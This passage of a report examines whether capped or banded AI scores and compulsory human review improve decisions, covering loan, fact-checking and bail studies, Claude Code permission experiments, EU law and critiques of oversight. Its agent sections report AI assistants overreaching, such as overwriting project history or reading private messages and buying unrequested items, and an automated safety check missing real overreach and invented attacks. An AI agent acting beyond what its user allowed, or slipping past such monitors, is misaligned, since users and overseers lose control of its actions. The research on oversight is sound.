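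The experiment would be large but affordable. Suppose people's checking rates typically differ from the average by about 25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, the researchers would need about 98 people in each of the six groups, or 588 in all. At 30 seconds a claim, the participants would work about 4,900 hours. This would cost about £61,000 before bonuses at £12.50 an hour, the rate Poelitz and colleagues paid. A smaller version with claims staff would also be worthwhile, since almost all the participants in the experiments on displayed confidence were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for an hour or less.

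## Do bands and labels on risk scores change decisions?

A cap puts all of a system's highest-scoring cases into one band, so studies of banded scores help predict its effects. Lenders and courts have used bands for years. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that the US mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac run software that sorts loan applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". Bail judges in Kentucky have heard only that a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. Bands can change decisions, but the effect depends on where the cutoffs are and whether the labels include a recommended action.

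### A yes-or-no signal for loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their theory that a less informative score can lead to better decisions on 149 American loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists read shortened versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, which included the applicant's income, age, time in their current job and three credit scores. Home Credit's records showed whether each applicant had repaid on time. The specialists approved or refused each loan and earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

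After ten practice applications, each specialist decided 50 more, in five sets of ten. They had no AI help for one set, and for another they saw the AI's estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay. For the other three, they saw only whether that estimate was above or below a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%.

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| nothing | 67.8% |
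| exact estimate | 69.8% |
| above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% signal beat the exact estimate by 4 points and no AI by 6. Adjusting for differences between the applications cut its lead over the exact estimate to 2.9 points, still more than chance would easily explain. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with it than with the exact estimate, or roughly three seconds per application. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted before the experiment that the 50% line would do best. They included the other two lines as placebos, and these did about as well as no AI.

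Even the best signal left most of the AI's value unused. Approving every loan would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI's estimate would have been right 82%. The specialists' own opinions of an applicant didn't help predict repayment once the AI's estimate was known. The 50% signal helped by getting them to overrule the AI less often, whereas supporters of a cap want people to question the system more.

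### Why the line has to match the decision

The explanation depends on what Dreyfuss and Hoong call "disagreement regions", the cases in which a person would decide differently from an ideal reader with the same information. Coarsening can shrink such a region by grouping cases the person gets wrong with cases she gets right.

Suppose a specialist averages her own estimate with the AI's and approves the loan if the result is above 50%, although she should ignore her own estimate and approve whenever the AI's is above 50%. Suppose also that when she sees only the AI's yes-or-no signal, she treats a yes as 80% and a no as 25%, which are the AI's average estimates for applicants above and below the 50% line. The table shows her decisions on three applicants, with her combined estimate in brackets.

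| Her estimate | AI's estimate | Right decision | With the exact estimate | With the 50% signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | approve | refuse (45%) | approve (55%) |
| 70% | 40% | refuse | approve (55%) | refuse (47.5%) |
| 10% | 95% | approve | approve (52.5%) | refuse (45%) |

The first two applicants are in her disagreement region, and the signal corrects both mistakes. It groups the 60% applicant with much stronger ones, which makes the AI's support look stronger than the 60% estimate would alone. For the third applicant, the same grouping does harm by making a 95% estimate look weaker. Coarsening therefore helps only if cases like the first two are more common than cases like the third.

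Most of the improvement in the experiment came from approving good applicants whom the specialists would otherwise have refused, particularly when the specialists' own estimate was between 34% and 66%. The specialists tended to follow the signal when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and their own opinion outside that range.

A line in the wrong place puts cases that need different decisions in the same group. With the line at 70%, the first applicant in the table gets a "no" although the specialist should approve the loan. With the line at 30%, the second applicant gets a "yes" although the specialist should refuse it.

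Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best line is usually close to the score at which someone who saw only the AI's estimate would change their decision. If accepting a good case gains G and accepting a bad one loses L, that score is

t = L / (G + L).

The experiment rewarded both kinds of correct decision equally, so t was 50%. If a bad loan lost nine times as much as a good one gained, t would be 90%. The result is approximate. It assumes that moving the line slightly wouldn't much change who follows the signal, and that the cases in which people follow the signal are similar to the rest.

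The claims reviewer is choosing between paying a claim and opening the file. If a check costs £20 and a wrong payment costs £1,000, she should open the file when the system's confidence is below 98%. A cap at 90% puts every claim scoring 90% or more in one band, which mixes 300 claims she should check with 300 she should pay unopened. The experiment's 30% line had the same fault, because it mixed applicants who deserved a loan with applicants who didn't. A cap at 98.5% would merge only claims she should pay unopened, but it wouldn't give her a reason to check any of them.

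A designer who sets one cap for every use can't avoid this problem, because the right threshold depends on the stakes. The reviewer's threshold would be 90% if the wrong payment cost £200, and 99.8% if it cost £10,000.

The theory also covers people who give the AI too much weight. If a reviewer pays claims scored at 90% too readily, the designer should group those claims with weaker ones so that they look worse. This merges low scores, as in Kolotilin and colleagues' theory, whereas a cap merges high ones.

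The best cutoff can also differ between people doing the same job. Men gained 4.8 points of accuracy from seeing the 50% signal instead of the exact estimate, while women gained 1.4. From the specialists' past decisions, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated that 30% of them would do best with the 70% cutoff and 15% with the 30% cutoff. They predict that giving each person their best cutoff would add another 2.5 points. They have registered a second experiment to test tailored signals (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*).

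Letting people choose their own display may not achieve this. Given the choice, 69 of the 149 specialists picked the exact estimate, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no AI. Many said they would put the line above 50%, although the 70% line had produced the lowest accuracy.

### Three bands for fact-checkers

Bands made no difference in a larger experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Members of the American public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They usually saw a calibrated probability from the language model GPT-4o that the statement was true. Unlike participants in most experiments on displayed confidence, they could also check the statement, using a link to a Google search.

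In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, with the exact probabilities shown. In the second, 2,000 other people judged statements under several designs. One design replaced the exact probability with the average for its band, so the screen could show only 24%, 57% or 81%. People classified 72.5% of statements correctly with the three bands and 72.3% with exact probabilities, a difference easily explained by chance. When they knew only what share of all the statements was true, they classified 68.9% correctly.

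The three-band display comes close to a cap. GPT-4o's probability could be as high as 100%, but nobody in this condition saw a number above 81%. There was also reason to think a limit might make people more careful, because in the first stage they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the screen showed 100% than when it showed 50%.

But the bands didn't make people check more overall. People spent 44.6 seconds per statement with exact probabilities and 0.1 seconds longer with bands. The share of statements for which they reported using an outside source rose 0.3 percentage points, from 63%. They may have taken more care over the statements GPT-4o was surest about and less over others in the same band. If so, the bands shifted effort between statements without increasing the total, as clipping does with an informed reader's doubt.

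This is only an approximate test of the insurer's cap, because the 81% was the true average for its band, whereas a bare 90% on the insurer's screen understates the system's accuracy. The result therefore applies more to a cap that people understand than to one they take literally.

Agarwal and colleagues have a general way to predict whether merging scores will help. Let V(x) be the share of statements people classify correctly when the screen shows a probability of x. Suppose a band merges equal numbers of statements at 70% and 100%, so that the screen shows 85% for all of them. Merging them improves accuracy only if

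V(0.85) > [V(0.70) + V(1.00)] / 2.

For a band to help, people must do better when shown 85% than they do on average when shown the two original numbers. In the experiment, V curved the other way, so exact probabilities were at least as good as any bands. Three bands did almost as well as exact probabilities because V was nearly straight within each band.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the mix of cases behind it. This wasn't exactly true, because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also slightly easier for people. But the method still predicted people's accuracy with the three bands to within a percentage point.

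Under the same framework, merging the highest scores would help in some cases, for example when people give too little weight to the AI's advice, especially its most confident advice. This is awkward for supporters of a cap, who fear that people give confident advice too much weight. If high scores made people much lazier, the best design could be to merge the middling scores and show the extreme ones exactly. People would then see a score near 50% for all the uncertain cases and work on them, and they would lose little by following the AI on the rest.

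The most accurate design let GPT-4o decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and gave people the remaining statements with GPT-4o's exact probabilities. This combination got 74.9% of statements right. When people judged the confident cases themselves, they did worse than if they had followed GPT-4o, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. People were useful on the uncertain cases, getting 62% right when GPT-4o's probability was 50%.

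People may have less to contribute as AI systems improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in fact-checking, the best combination of people and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. This matters to the case for a cap, which is meant for very accurate systems. The estimate may apply less to many other jobs, where people have more information that the AI lacks.

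### When people know something the system doesn't

The loan experiment used professionals and a yes-or-no signal, while the fact-checking experiment used members of the public and bands labelled with probabilities. But the most important difference is probably that the fact-checkers could look things up, whereas the loan specialists knew nothing useful beyond the AI's estimate. Any display that made the specialists follow the AI more was therefore likely to help. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a yes-or-no signal would also be best in their fact-checking experiment if the only aim were to get people to follow the AI.

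Experts can improve on an algorithm's predictions in some cases. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for groups of patients whom an algorithm couldn't tell apart and asked whether doctors could. In spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays, the doctors were no more accurate than the algorithms on average. But for nearly 30% of patients, their judgement could improve on the algorithm's prediction, and the paper's method could identify those patients in advance.

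People also differ in how much they can improve on an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they did, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm and 10% were more accurate. Most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. A display that encouraged judges to follow the algorithm would therefore make most of them more accurate but the best ones less accurate.

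The loan result may not apply to a claims reviewer who opens a file, because she learns something new from it. If she only glances at the recommendation and decides whether it feels right, she is in the same position as the loan specialists.

### Risk levels in Kentucky's courts

Kentucky's bail system offers evidence of how people respond to labels when their job or reputation is at stake, which experiments can't show. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case and could report the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. The risk level came from a checklist worth up to 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge heard the level but not the points, and usually decided within a few minutes.

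Defendants with 5 and 6 points had different labels despite being almost identical on the checklist, while defendants with 6 and 13 points had the same label. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this grouping to study the labels. Albright reconstructed the points for about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, when the checklist stayed the same.

In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright compared how sharply bail decisions changed at the line between low and moderate risk before and after the law, and estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Her method works only because judges treated defendants on either side of the line differently, so a one-point difference on a checklist could affect a person's bail by changing the label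 the judge heard from "low" to "moderate".

The law also recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could overrule the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Lenient bail became about 50% more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the change for high-risk defendants. Some of this increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the levels. Allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

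She also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Judges could easily see without a checklist that these people were low-risk, yet lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for them.

The recommendation's effect also depended on where the legislature set the cutoff. About 90% of defendants were in the low or moderate groups, but judges had previously given lenient bail in only 32% of cases. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, so by setting it at 14, the legislature pushed for much more lenient decisions.

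### Labels that shift the blame

The recommendation gave the judges no new information about risk, since it followed automatically from a level they could already hear. Albright suggests that it changed who would take the blame. In her model, a judge requires money when

P_m × C_m > P_d × C_d.

P_m is the chance that a defendant released without paying will miss court or be arrested again, and C_m is the blame the judge would then face. P_d is the chance that requiring money will keep the defendant in jail, and C_d is the downside for the judge of detaining someone. An official recommendation to be lenient lowers C_m, because the judge can shift blame to the legislature if something goes wrong.

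If recommendations mattered only for the information they contain, the new one should have had no effect. The large effect Albright found fits her account, but bail records don't show what judges were thinking. Some may simply have felt they ought to follow a new law.

Other evidence suggests that recommendations can move decisions. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which found that calculation mistakes that made the recommended sentence too high or too low affected the actual sentence. She also cites a study of US immigration detention, in which releases fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their software. But the software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

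Most studies of risk scores can't separate these effects. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that adopting a risk score in Texas led to more releases without money bail and less detention before trial, but their comparison covers the whole change in procedure. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, stress that the results depend on how judges use such tools. In Virginia, people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones, but judges seem to have used the scores less over time.

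The same reasoning applies to the claims reviewer. Suppose her cut-off is 98% mostly because she would be blamed for a £1,000 mistake. If the screen shows "recommended: pay" and this reduces the cost to her of a wrong payment by 60%, to £400, her cut-off falls to 95%. She will then pay a claim scored at 96%, which she would have checked without the label. If the screen shows "recommended: check" instead, and ignoring it doubles the cost of a mistake to £2,000, her cut-off rises to 99%.

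A designer could also merge the top scores to get people to follow the system. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe a model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which people face an extra penalty for mistakes they make by going against a recommendation. In that model, a good display shows only a recommendation when the score is very high or very low, and only the exact score in between. Like a cap, this display hides differences among the highest scores, but it includes a recommendation to act on them.

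Turnitin's AI-writing detector hides low scores instead of capping high ones. It shows an asterisk in place of scores from 1% to 19%, so a teacher has no low percentage to quote against a student. The company set this threshold with a particular decision in mind, so it is better targeted than a general cap. But it can change what a teacher does only if she would have acted on a score below 20%. A teacher who investigates only above 50% would treat 12% and an asterisk the same way.

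A score capped at 90% comes with no instruction, so its effect may depend on what managers tell staff about it. If they expect staff to open every file marked 90%, a reviewer who pays a claim without opening the file takes a personal risk. The students who apparently ignored the word "Verify" in Skitka's flight simulation had much less to lose. But if reviewers check because managers expect it, the insurer could set the same rule for claims marked 99% and leave the score uncapped.

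## Does compulsory human review catch errors?

An insurer can order its staff to open every file marked 90%, but the order is worth only as much as the errors they find. The earlier examples assumed that a reviewer who opens a file always spots a wrong payment. Suppose instead that she spots a fraction r of them. If p is the system's chance of being right, L is the loss from a wrong payment and c is the cost of a check, checking pays for itself only when

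r × (1 − p) × L > c.

With a £20 check and a £1,000 loss, the break-even score depends heavily on how good she is.

| Share of errors she catches | Highest score at which a check pays for itself |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 13.6% | 85.3% |
| 5% | 60% |

The two lowest rates come from a large experiment in 2026. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of errors would be worth her cost only on the claims scored at 0.80. But a hasty look costs less than a proper check. At £2 a file, the same catch rate would pay for itself up to a score of 0.985.

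Sending a reviewer more claims can reduce the number of errors she catches. With the gate set at 0.95, capping the recorded score raised her load from 700 claims with 110 errors to 1,000 with 113. If she used to catch half of the errors, she now has to catch 48.7% of them to reach the same 55. If the longer queue lowers her catch rate to 48%, she catches about 54, fewer than she did without the cap.

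### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, used to ask for the user's permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment the company commissioned before it replaced most of those prompts with a language model that judges each action.

A research firm hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if a tester approved it. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

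Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 commands that the check allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. This suggests that people may miss the same cases as the machine, which would make human review less useful for catching its mistakes. However, the 5% figure is based on only 116 commands, and the testers weren't reviewing the check's decisions.

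Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while the check's rate stayed level. That looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. Testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. If an insurer shortened its reviewers' shifts, they might catch something like 17% of errors instead of 5%, which would be a big improvement, but they would still miss most errors.

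The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than a programmer working on a real project, but people who know somebody is watching them often take more care. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour the check, which spares its customers interruptions, and it published the results to explain a change to its product. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the check refused. This is the experiment's biggest gap, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

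Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, partly fills that gap. The version of the check it describes blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Usually, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Both accounts still recommend that people review high-stakes work themselves.

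### What people do with real prompts

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure proves little by itself, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine. It is worrying when combined with the results of the experiment.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. They may well do so, but a plan also gives them more to object to. A programmer can reject one because she prefers another approach, without having noticed any danger. Nobody has yet tested whether people find dangerous steps planted in plans.

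Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. An insurer has more control over its claims software than Anthropic has over its customers, but its staff could still get around a tedious rule, for example by opening and closing each file without reading it.

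Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This result is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

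### Rules written in advance

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans who didn't work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

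One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten, including all seven that overreached, for the group to decide. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

| | Asked about everything | Model screened first | Wrote rules first |
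|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreaching actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Participants who set rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who decided on each action as it came up. The gap was 20.1 percentage points after adjustment for differences between actions. It was 25.0 points among the first 94 participants, before Yan recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Both estimates are imprecise, and the main one, 20.1 points, could plausibly be anything from 8 to 32.

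The rules were weak because people mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The system then asked them about most of the overreach, and they approved two-thirds of it.

Cautious people may have chosen "never" and so avoided the prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer them. That could explain some of the high approval rate, but not the overall result. Even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, 60.4% of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't establish whether this happened, and participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

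Some of the approved "overreach" may have been welcome. In the group that decided everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that many travellers would appreciate. Excluding that call lowers the group's approval rate for overreach from 40.3% to 32.4%. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. The group also approved 94% of the necessary actions, so its members could tell most good proposals from bad ones.

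### How often to ask, and about what

Yan's participants stopped about 60% of the unwanted actions when asked about each one, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped 14%. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but two differences seem especially likely to matter. Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while the testers had to recognise danger in the text of a command. Also, more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were unwanted, so participants saw one every few prompts, while the testers saw one in a whole session.

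A claims reviewer working through the insurer's best group is closer to the testers. She would find an error about once in 100 files.

Neither experiment suggests that prompting people less often would be enough. In Yan's experiment, people who got 10 prompts approved slightly more overreach than people who got 18. In Anthropic's, people did badly from the beginning and then got worse. Fewer prompts might prevent the later decline, but they won't help a person who can't see what is wrong with the first one.

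The content of the question put to the reviewer probably matters more. She can judge "Pay £4,000 to a bank account opened last week?", but "Pay this claim? Confidence 90%" gives her no idea what to look for. A cap makes this problem worse because more cases appear to need attention and they look more alike.

Anthropic's two-stage check offers a way to estimate how good a person would have to be. A quick filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower model then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, which cuts the false alarms to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%. Suppose a person replaced the slower model. For every 1,000 harmless actions, she would get 85 false alarms instead of passing the work to a model that wrongly blocks 4. To stop as many dangerous actions as the model does, she would have to refuse

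0.83 / 0.934 = 89%

of those that reached her. The dangerous cases number only 52, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is far above anything the testers managed.

The automated check therefore looks like the better tool for routine commands. It goes back to asking the user after blocking three commands in a row or twenty in a session, so a prompt means that something unusual has happened. An insurer could also use software to compare every payment with the policy and send a person only the mismatches, with the reason for each. But attackers can fool software too. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's check with invented attacks, the check missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

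Some decisions are better made once, by setting a rule, than reviewed each time. Both private-data actions in Yan's simulated day were unnecessary, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule, though they couldn't have known that nothing useful would need their private data. The spending rule was harder to get right because it covered both a taxi the traveller needed and a lounge pass she didn't. A narrower rule, such as a limit on each payment, would separate such cases better.

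It also makes sense to ask for approval of plans, since there are fewer of them and people evidently engage with them. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving a plan protects the user only if software then stops the agent from departing from it.

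Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping reviewers alert and in practice by rotating them, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses to the interface. They also warn of a feedback loop when developers train systems on users' responses. If a reviewer approves wrong payments without reading them, each approval looks to the developers like a correct decision by the system. An insurer that raised its cap as approvals accumulated would then be raising it because the reviewer was inattentive.

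### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

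This part of the Act doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

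The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which should tell developers what they must do to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes to the Act mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only gained time.

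The missing standards matter because the article says so little about how to make oversight work. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found that the draft required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. Being aware of automation bias also doesn't mean people will resist it. In Skitka's flight simulation, telling people they had to verify every instruction made no detectable difference.

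A developer's argument that a cap counters automation bias would be weak if the cap were the only measure. Article 14 expects overseers to interpret the output correctly, and a screen that shows 90% for claims the system gets right 94.5% of the time makes that harder. The Act also requires developers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, so a cap would be difficult to keep secret. Disclosing the cap would fit the article better, but an attentive reader could then correct for it.

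A cap that forces review is closer to what the article describes, because someone with the power to refuse a payment reviews it before it is made. That person would still need the time and competence to use that power. The Act might not cover the insurer's system, because Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't include paying motor claims.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as live face recognition. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That separation is important. Adding a second crew member didn't reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, but the pairs there worked together and could rely on each other as well as on the computer.

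### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented.

An obvious way around rules on solely automated decisions is to have an employee click "approve". Data-protection authorities have tried to prevent this by insisting that a person's involvement be meaningful. Some official guidance also treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. This is a poor test when the system is accurate, because agreement rates may not distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. In the insurer's best group, a perfect reviewer would agree with 99% of the recommendations, and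 so would a reviewer who opened no files and refused an arbitrary one in every 100 claims.

The EU Court of Justice addressed a different loophole in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked the agency about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. In this case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan almost every time.

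The court worried that otherwise nobody would be properly accountable, because the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency could say that it hadn't made any decision.

The ruling makes actual reliance legally important, and changing actual reliance is the purpose of a cap. But a cap on high scores would not help the people Article 22 mainly protects. If a bank refuses everyone who scores below 60%, capping scores at 90% changes none of those refusals. Rescaling all the scores wouldn't help either if the bank moved its cut-off to match.

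To weaken the argument that a lender draws strongly on a score, a cap would have to lead the lender's staff to look at other evidence and sometimes reach a different answer. The agency would need to show this from the staff's decisions, and the 90% on the screen wouldn't be enough. The court didn't say how independent of the score those decisions would have to be.

The insurer is in a similar position if it buys its scores from a software company and refuses claims that score badly. It can cite the reviewer who signs each refusal, but if she works like Anthropic's testers after their fiftieth prompt, her signature would be weak evidence that a person made the decision.

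### Whether oversight rules do harm

Requiring human review that doesn't work may be worse than having no rule, because it gives people false reassurance. Green (2021) argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. Officials follow bad algorithmic advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they usually make the decision worse.

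Green argues that requiring human review makes it easier to adopt faulty tools. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. Concerned about the program's errors, the court required warnings to accompany the score. It said the score mustn't determine the sentence, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can't change any decision. He says that if the court didn't trust the program, it should have kept the program out of the courtroom until it improved.

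Like a cap, the list of warnings leaves the official to work out what to do, and it lets the supplier say it warned people.

Green also worries that requiring human review shifts blame onto the reviewers. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had far more say than the investigators over whether the police used it. A cap could shift blame in the same way. If the insurer's system wrongly refuses a claim, its vendor can say that the screen showed a one-in-ten chance of error and that the reviewer should have checked, even if she never had time to.

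The Anthropic experiment supports Green's claim that people make poor overseers. Yan's results are more favourable to human reviewers, and Green himself cites research in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Green's claim is too strong if it means that people never help, but he is right that lawmakers shouldn't assume they do.

Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. He would require a government agency to justify in writing both the algorithm and the human review it proposes, with evidence that the review works. The public would then have to approve the plan. Anthropic gathered somewhat similar evidence when it measured how many dangerous commands people caught, and it replaced the prompts after finding that people caught very few. But the company designed the test, judged the result and sells the product, which is the arrangement Green's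 public review is meant to prevent.

Laux accepts much of the criticism and proposes strengthening oversight by checking overseers as democracies check officials, rather than simply trusting them. Overseers would have to give reasons, serve for limited periods and make some decisions collectively, and others could hold them to account. He also distinguishes people who take part in a decision from people who audit it afterwards. For the insurer, an auditor who properly investigates 30 claims a week might find more errors than a reviewer who glances at 1,000, but only after the insurer had paid the claims.

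Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Others include explaining the decision, treating the people affected with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. They warn lawmakers against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which is to add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and forget that the combination has weaknesses of its own. They advise lawmakers to decide what the person is for and then regulate the whole arrangement, including the person's training and workload, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

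On this view, a cap might be defensible as a way of slowing people down even if it caught few errors. But the insurer would have to state that purpose, and it couldn't also tell customers that a person had checked their claims. A short compulsory delay on large payments would slow people down more reliably.

Under Green's test, the insurer would need evidence that reviewers catch more errors with the cap than without it. It could plant claims it knows are wrong in the queue, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. With 100 planted claims spread across its staff, it could estimate their catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. If reviewers catch about half the errors, the insurer could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points between the two displays with 100 planted claims under each, and would need nearly 400 under each to detect a 10-point difference. It would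 have to add them slowly, because a queue with many more errors than usual could make reviewers more alert than usual.
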